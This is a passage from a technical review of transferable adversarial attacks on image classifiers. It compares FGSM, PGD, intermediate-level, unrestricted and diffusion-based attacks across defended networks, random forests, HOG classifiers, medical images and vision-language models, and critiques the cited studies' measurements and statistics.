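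Sharma and Chen also tried training the network against larger PGD budgets. At budgets of 0.4 and above, its accuracy fell to between 10 and 11.4% even on clean digits, the same as if it gave one answer every time. Raising the L-infinity budget in training was therefore not enough to defend against EAD's changes.

It is less certain that the changes are hard to see. Sharma and Chen judged this by looking at example images and comparing L1 and L2 norms. Their side-by-side images compare PGD at 0.8 with EAD at $\kappa = 10$, which has the same average L-infinity norm. PGD's noise is far more obvious, but that version of EAD fooled the victim only 39.9% of the time. At $\kappa = 30$, EAD's changes have an L1 norm of 34, equivalent to turning 34 pixels from black to white. The average MNIST pixel has a value of about 0.13, so the pixel values in a whole image add up to about 100, and EAD's changes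 total about a third of that. A person would surely notice, even if the digit stayed readable.

### A larger change inside the network

Another approach keeps the pixel norm constraint but enlarges the perturbation's effect on the network's features, which are the numbers each layer computes from the previous layer's output. Two perturbations of equal size in pixels can change these features by very different amounts.

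Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used this freedom. Their attack starts from an adversarial example that some other attack has made on the source, and records how that example changes the features at one chosen middle layer. Call this change $\Delta'$. The attack then returns to the clean image and takes sign-gradient steps, clipped to the usual L-infinity budget, to find a new example whose feature change $\Delta''$ maximises the dot product

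$$\Delta' \cdot \Delta'' = \|\Delta'\|\,\|\Delta''\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two feature changes. Suppose $\Delta'$ has length 1. Keeping the same direction and length gives a score of 1, while tripling the length and turning by 45 degrees gives $3 \times 0.71$, or about 2.1. A large enough feature change can therefore make up for a direction further from that of $\Delta'$. A second version scores length and direction separately, with a weight that the attacker can tune. It transferred about a point better, but needed a different weight for each model.

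On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues built examples on a ResNet-18 and tried them on three other architectures. The table gives the average victim error rates:

| Starting attack | On its own | With the intermediate-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 50.4% | 69.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, random target | 13.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepFool | 11.4% | 53.9% |

The method helped in every row, by about 40 points for the two minimum-norm attacks. So a Carlini-Wagner perturbation that hardly transfers can still serve as a starting point for one that does, which supports the earlier explanation that the attack's main weakness is stopping too soon. With I-FGSM as the start, the source's error rate fell from 96.7% to 92.4% while the victims' rose by 19 points, so fooling the source more thoroughly can't be the reason for the gain.

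Huang and colleagues fixed only the L-infinity budget. Minimum-norm attacks use almost none of such a budget, and ten large sign steps use much of it, so RMSE must rise considerably in the last two rows. The I-FGSM row is better evidence for the role of features, though its two perturbations may also differ in size.

The choice of layer also matters. Huang and colleagues estimated the best direction for transfer by attacking all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once. I-FGSM's direction came closer to this estimate in later layers, but the last few layers worked worse. The researchers suggest this is because the source model is almost linear there, more so than other models, which makes the linear approximation a poor guide to the victim model.

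Later work also reports that a large change in the features helps, and *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) states this as a general empirical finding. Huang and colleagues accept straying from the guide to get a larger change, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the deviation can make the attack worse. They look for a good direction and a large feature change in a single optimisation, instead of fixing the direction first.

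### Unrestricted attacks

In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) extended their validation-model method to an unrestricted attack, which has no limit on pixel changes. An encoder network turns the image into feature channels. The mean and standard deviation of each channel describe the image's style, roughly its colours and textures. The attack scales each mean and standard deviation up or down, and a decoder network turns the result back into a picture.

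The factors can't exceed 3.5, so this "unrestricted" attack has an L-infinity limit, applied to the logarithms of the factors instead of to pixels. The attacker can therefore still use sign steps, momentum and random resizing.

They crafted examples on three ImageNet models and tested them on Inception-ResNet v2:

| Attack | Restriction | Success on source models | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
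| ReColorAdv | colour changes | 89.7% | 9.1% |
| Feature-space attack | style changes | 54.2% | 12.4% |
| The same with momentum, resizing and a limit chosen per image | style changes | 95.5% | 58.3% |
| Best pixel attack, limit chosen per image | L-infinity, up to 20 grey levels | – | 82.5% |

Dropping the pixel norm didn't by itself produce good transfer. Most of the improvement from 12.4% to 58.3% came from techniques that L-infinity attackers had already developed, since the attack with momentum and resizing but a fixed limit reached 51.3%. The best pixel attack still did 24 points better. (Both per-image figures are slightly flattering, because Liu, Zhang and Zhang tuned the stopping threshold on the victim.)

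Their combined score, which rewards both success and small changes, can't be meaningfully compared between the style attack (31.3%) and the other attack (10.7%). The score divides by the size of the change, which is measured in style factors for the first and grey levels for the second.

The pixel attack did more damage to all four modern classifiers without adversarial training, but the style attack did more against models that resist L-infinity changes. On five adversarially trained networks, average accuracy was 72.9% on clean images, 70.2% under the best pixel attack and 37.8% under the style attack. This fits the MNIST result, where leaving the L-infinity norm also helped against a victim model trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

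### Colours, shapes and image generators

Other unrestricted attacks differ mainly in what they let the attacker change. *ColorFool*, a 2019 recolouring attack, allows colour changes of any size, but keeps them within a natural range for each kind of object and spares regions such as people, where viewers notice odd colours. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) chooses among 20 realistic colour distributions for each type of object, and claims high transferability even against defences built for norm-bounded attacks. However, *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) says that colour attacks often gain naturalness but lose transferability. ReColorAdv's 9.1% fits that description. Both views could hold if the attacks that transfer well are the ones that change colours more strongly.

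Since 2023, much of this work has used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The attacker can alter the latent, which is the model's compressed version of the image, and then use the model to turn it back into a picture. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack with being the first to do this, and with improving transfer and appearance. A single change to the latent can alter thousands of pixels together, for instance by changing the texture of fur, so the pixel norm may be large even though the result looks natural.

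Some of these methods also keep a pixel budget. Diff-PGD, from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), uses a budget of 16/255 in some of its examples and passes the image through a diffusion model during the search. Its images transferred better than PGD's and were harder to spot in a survey of 87 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. However, PGD is a weak baseline for transferability.

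*IDATA* (2026), the newest such attack, makes the broader claim that relaxing pixel-wise limits both improves transfer and makes the changes less visible. *AdvAD*, a 2025 attack designed for low visibility, suggests that these two goals still conflict. It transferred better than other restricted low-visibility attacks at lower perturbation strength, but the paper says it is inevitably weaker than attacks that search larger spaces and aim at transfer. An attack without a norm bound may balance transfer and visibility better than PGD, but its transfer rate needs to be reported with a measure of visible change, just as PGD's needs to be reported with its perturbation budget.

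### Who decides what is visible?

Experimenters often use automatic measures of visibility. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists PSNR and LPIPS beside SSIM, the measure that Petrov and Hospedales preferred. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is only the RMSE on another scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

PSNR depends only on the RMSE between two images, and a higher value means the altered image is closer to the original. An RMSE of 16 grey levels gives a PSNR of 24 decibels, and PGD's typical RMSE of 7 gives 31. A natural-looking change of colour therefore scores the same as coloured speckle with the same RMSE. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and usually agrees better with human judgement.

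But LPIPS is a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) showed that an attacker can fool it with examples that also transfer to other similarity measures. A good LPIPS score is therefore weak evidence if the attack optimised that score, and studies with people are a useful check. Researchers can ask viewers whether they can tell the altered image from the original, or whether it looks natural on its own. A recoloured car may look natural even if viewers can tell it from the original, and that is enough for an attacker whose victim never sees the original.

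*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) evaluated 23 transfer attacks. According to the summary of its results in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), many strong transfer attacks were more visible by the same measures than plain PGD at the same L-infinity budget of 16/255. Matching the pixel budget therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison.

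Perturbation size may explain much of this, since momentum attacks use more of their perturbation budget than PGD does. Their changes are larger and easier to see, even though the stated limit is the same.

### Crossing the limit only during the search

An attacker can also exceed the limit temporarily and return to it before submitting the image, as in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). With a budget of 8 grey levels, this attack lets each pixel move by up to 12 for the first ten steps of a 30-step cycle. It then lowers the limit to 8, tightens it to 4 for one step, and returns it to 8 for the rest of the cycle. The wide and tight limits move closer to 8 in later cycles, starting with 10 and 6 in the second. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to within 8 levels of the original and checks whether that copy fools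 the model, so a successful example never exceeds the budget.

The wider limit lets the search cross regions where an ordinary attack would get stuck, and the tight step pulls it back from the edge of the box. Pan and colleagues compared the method with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on 105 defended models. The method had the higher success rate on 95 of them and needed about a sixteenth as many gradient computations.

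This comparison didn't test transfer, because the attack computed its gradients on the same model it was trying to fool. Searching better on the source model may not help against another model. If it did, perturbation size could again be part of the reason, since clipping from 12 back to 8 leaves every pixel that had moved beyond 8 exactly at the limit.

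## Does the ranking hold for defended models and other kinds of data?

So far the victims have mostly been undefended image classifiers. FGSM usually still beats short runs of I-FGSM or PGD when the victim is trained on adversarial examples, has its inputs cleaned, isn't a neural network, or classifies data other than photographs. However, several of these studies have flaws that weaken them as evidence.

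### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues explained why the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples looked safer than it was. Because the training examples came from the network's own gradients, training could reduce the loss either by teaching the network to classify them correctly or by distorting the loss surface near each image so that the gradient there was a poor guide for an attack. Training seems to have done a good deal of the second. A single step towards the least likely class gave an error rate of 26.6%, but adding a small random step first raised it to 64.8%. The single step without the random one gave 36.3% when it was computed on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred to the defended network.

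Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks, which the defender trains beforehand and keeps fixed. For each batch of images, the defender randomly picks the network in training or one of the fixed ones, runs the single-step attack on it, and replaces half the batch with the results. The network in training can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradients.

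They tested the result with 20 transferred attacks at a budget of 16/256. These were five methods, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, each run on three unfamiliar networks separately and then on all three together. The last column gives the victim's error rate under the most damaging of the 20:

| Victim and training | Clean images | Single step on the victim itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
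| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, own examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

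The worst transferred attack raised the error rate above its clean-image level by 29 percentage points on the ordinary Inception v3, 19 on the one trained on its own adversarial examples, and 9 or 10 on the two with ensemble training. Ensemble training weakened every transferred attack, but FGSM attacks still did the most damage, even though the defended networks had been trained on single-step examples. Iterative attacks remained dangerous only when the attacker could run them on the defended network itself.

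The method didn't always help. For one of four small MNIST architectures, adding examples from one fixed network raised the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 32.5% to 38.6%.

The 2017 contest mentioned earlier also showed that a defence with high average accuracy can do badly against some attacks. The winner, a denoiser, averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. Another team randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

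### Denoisers and purifiers

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes five defended victims. One is adversarially trained, and one uses randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The other three try to remove the perturbation before classification. HGD is the denoiser that won the 2017 contest, NRP is a later purifying network, and DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. These are the victim error rates for examples built on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255:

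| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MI-FGSM with blurred gradients | 41.7% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

FGSM scores higher than I-FGSM in every column. In the first two, though, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are within about a point of each other, and differences that small could easily be chance with 1,000 images. Adversarial training and smoothing usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so the models probably make many of these errors on clean images too.

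On DiffPure, FGSM also beats MI-FGSM, although MI-FGSM did better on all seven undefended victims. This may be partly because FGSM's perturbation is larger, so more of it could survive the noise DiffPure adds. The shape of the perturbation also seems to matter. Blurring the gradient, which makes neighbouring pixels change together, more than doubled MI-FGSM's success against DiffPure but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on an undefended Swin transformer. An attacker who tuned on undefended networks would therefore leave out the blurring, even though it helps against a purifier.

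Defences built for one norm can fail against other kinds of change. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, and this alone made the network about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network within a budget of 0.3. This supports the earlier explanation of why EAD, which makes a few large changes, did so well against the PGD-trained network. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before running I-FGSM reduced both networks' accuracy to 65%, although both still recognised digits that had only been rotated.

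### Between convolutional networks and transformers

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM is much smaller when the victim is a transformer. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM averaged 45.2% on the three undefended convolutional victims and ten-step I-FGSM averaged 29.3%. On the four transformers, FGSM averaged 16.0% and I-FGSM 12.3%. MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM grew slightly, from 4 points on the convolutional victims to 7 on the transformers.

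OPS overcame the poor transfer from ResNet-50 to transformers, averaging 94.8% on the same four models. Transfer in the other direction may be easier. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that momentum attacks built on ViT-B, a transformer, averaged 51.6% on transformers and 50.2% on convolutional networks. Changing how the source model processes the image during the attack raised these to 84.7% and 83.8%. The two studies used different victims, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

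Using several transformers as sources also helps. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes ten-step attacks on altered versions of four source models, with a budget of 16. Its method raised I-FGSM's success rate against the transformer LeViT-256 from 78.6% to 95.4%, and averaged 88.3% success against convolutional networks. So I-FGSM, which transfers poorly from a single ResNet-50, can transfer well from several models.

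### From a neural network to a random forest

Unlike a neural network, a random forest has no useful gradient, because it takes a vote among decision trees that compare input values with fixed thresholds. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* reports attacks on a forest of 200 trees that labels Windows programs as malicious or harmless. Its input is 30 numbers per program, such as the file size and the number of imported functions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The source model was a small neural network trained to copy the forest's labels. PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget.

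The last column below estimates how FGSM would do with perturbations as short as PGD's, by interpolating between FGSM's own results:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD | PGD's L2 norm, relative to FGSM's | FGSM at PGD's L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.84 | – |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% | 0.82 | 21.6% |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 0.80 | 25.4% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.79 | 30.3% |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 0.79 | 34.6% |
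| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.78 | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.78 | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.77 | 52.9% |

FGSM leads at every budget, and its best result is 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. But PGD's perturbations were 21% shorter on average. For budgets from 0.02 to 0.15, FGSM's average lead is 6.1 points at equal budget and about 2.5 at equal L2 norm, so its larger perturbations probably explain more than half of the lead. This is plausible because a forest compares features with thresholds, and a change that stops just short of a threshold doesn't alter the result of that test.

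FGSM's lead also grows with the budget, from 3 points to 9, while PGD's relative length falls. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes a similar trend for images, where FGSM and seven-step PGD produced increasingly different perturbations as the budget rose. The choice between the two attacks may hardly matter at small budgets.

FGSM's success rate stops rising at 0.15, while PGD's is still rising slightly at 0.20. The forest mislabels 11.8% of programs without any attack, and the success rates include such errors.

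FGSM's lead over PGD is probably real for this pair of models, but the reported significance tests are wrong. They treat the eight budgets as eight observations and give a *t* of 4.9 for a two-sample test and 5.2 for a paired one, whereas recomputing them from the table gives about 1.0 and 6.6. The eight results also aren't independent, because they come from the same two models and the same programs. Counting programs at one budget is a better check. At 0.15, FGSM fooled the forest on about 110 more of the 1,195 test programs than PGD did. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 34, even if the attacks had disagreed on almost every program.

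The study attributes FGSM's lead to PGD overfitting the source. If so, PGD should fool the source more often than FGSM does, but the published figures don't show this. The study's "transferability score" is an attack's success rate on the forest divided by its success rate on the source. Dividing the forest success rates by these scores gives a success rate of about 66% on the source for both attacks at all eight budgets. That can't be right if success on the source rises with the budget, as the study also reports.

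The researchers acknowledge that their results are an upper limit because the attacks changed only the 30 numbers and never rebuilt a working program from them.

### Classifiers built on hand-designed features

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked classifiers whose only input is a summary of an image's edges, called a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). The HOG records how strongly the edges in each small cell of the image run in each direction. One might expect such a coarse description to filter out adversarial noise.

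They built FGSM and ten-step PGD examples on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The victims were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, two support vector machines (one linear, one with a curved boundary) and a small neural network, all working from HOG features. The table gives accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Victim | New clean images | Clean images used for the attack | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
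|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| Curved support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Small neural network | – | 48.5% | 28.0% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 28.8% |

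FGSM did more damage in every row and in all 40 combinations of victim and HOG settings tested. Doubling the budget made both attacks stronger on every victim.

From the first two columns, Hsain and colleagues appear to have attacked the same images they used to train the victims. The curved support vector machine labelled 74.3% of these correctly but only 33.4% of new images, so it had largely memorised them. FGSM at 4/255 cut its accuracy to 31.0%, about the same as on new images, so the perturbation may have done little more than stop it from recognising images it had memorised. The linear machine is a better test because it had hardly memorised anything, and its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. At 8/255, every victim with a reported figure did much worse than it did on new clean images.

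FGSM examples transferred better than PGD examples from VGG16 to AlexNet, another neural network, as well as to the HOG classifiers. On AlexNet, FGSM reduced accuracy from 90% to about 77%, and PGD only to about 83%. Hsain and colleagues describe FGSM's lead on the HOG classifiers as a reversal of the order found among neural networks. PGD was stronger on VGG16, but that attack did not involve transfer.

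They again explain this by PGD overfitting the source, but the size of the perturbation could again be responsible. At 8/255, FGSM can change the difference between neighbouring pixels by 16 levels, which creates false edges in smooth areas. A smaller perturbation creates weaker ones. Random noise would create false edges too, so the experiment needed a random-noise control. It also needed a usable measure of perturbation size. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked images was reportedly 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD, but a change of 8/255 should leave it above 0.99 for typical photographs.

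FGSM thus also outperforms I-FGSM or PGD on convolutional networks, transformers, purifiers, a random forest and HOG classifiers. In all these recent tests, the iterative attack had the same L-infinity budget as FGSM and only ten steps. The tests extend the old result to new targets, but they don't separate the effect of the attack method from the effect of perturbation size.

### Medical images

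On medical images, the ranking almost disappears. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reports results for seven attacks at five budgets on skin, tissue, eye and chest images. The target models were four convolutional networks and three transformers, and examples were transferred only between networks of the same kind. FGSM, PGD, I-FGSM and three momentum attacks all averaged between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen models, while an ensemble attack reached 92.3%.

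We probably can't learn much about the attacks from these averages. The networks had ImageNet weights and weren't fine-tuned on the medical images, so they may have mislabelled most images before any attack. Random guessing would be wrong on 80%, 86% and 89% of images in the datasets with five, seven and nine classes. The transformers' 100% error rate on chest X-rays also suggests that they had never learned the task.

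Raising the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, hardly changed success on unseen models, which stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. High baseline errors would explain this, so the result is weak evidence against the usual benefit of a larger budget.

The ensemble attack combined gradients from all the networks in a family, apparently including the victim, in which case its 92.3% isn't a transfer result.

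The study also found almost no correlation between attack success and SSIM, PSNR or the L2 norm. Across all 3,500 combinations of attack, budget, dataset and models, the correlation between success and the L2 norm was 0.03. The study concludes that success and visible damage need separate measures. That is sensible, but baseline errors dominated the success rate, so it couldn't have correlated strongly with these measures.

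### Models that match images with text

CLIP, ALBEF and TCL are vision-language models that can match photographs with captions. An attack on caption retrieval succeeds if the model no longer ranks a correct caption first. *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) compares attacks built on ALBEF, with these results on the Flickr30k photographs:

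| Attack | What it changes | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 57.0% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| BERT-Attack | words | 11.6% | 12.8% | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| SGA | image and words | 97.0% | 45.8% | 32.4% | 35.1% |

PGD hardly transfers, even to TCL, whose design is close to ALBEF's. SGA appears to transfer much better, but it beats the words-only attack by 33 points on TCL and just 3 points on the two CLIP models, so its image perturbation may add very little on CLIP. Judging how well an image perturbation transfers therefore requires comparing the success rate of the combined image and text attack with that of a words-only attack.

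A larger budget does help on related models, as the earlier chatbot experiment with CLIP sources showed.

The choice of source model can matter as much as the choice of attack. *VEAttack* (2025) describes replacing an ordinary CLIP encoder with FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images. Examples built on FARE succeeded against ALBEF 35.4% of the time in caption retrieval, compared with 22.4% for SGA and 27.8% for DRA, two more elaborate attacks that used the ordinary encoder.

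Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite with their defended sources. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on single-step examples built on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% on those built on the Inception v3 trained on its own examples. The kind of defence may explain the conflicting results, because single-step training had distorted that network's gradients. A robust source with informative gradients can help an attacker, while one whose gradients mislead a direct attack also produces weaker examples for attacking other models.
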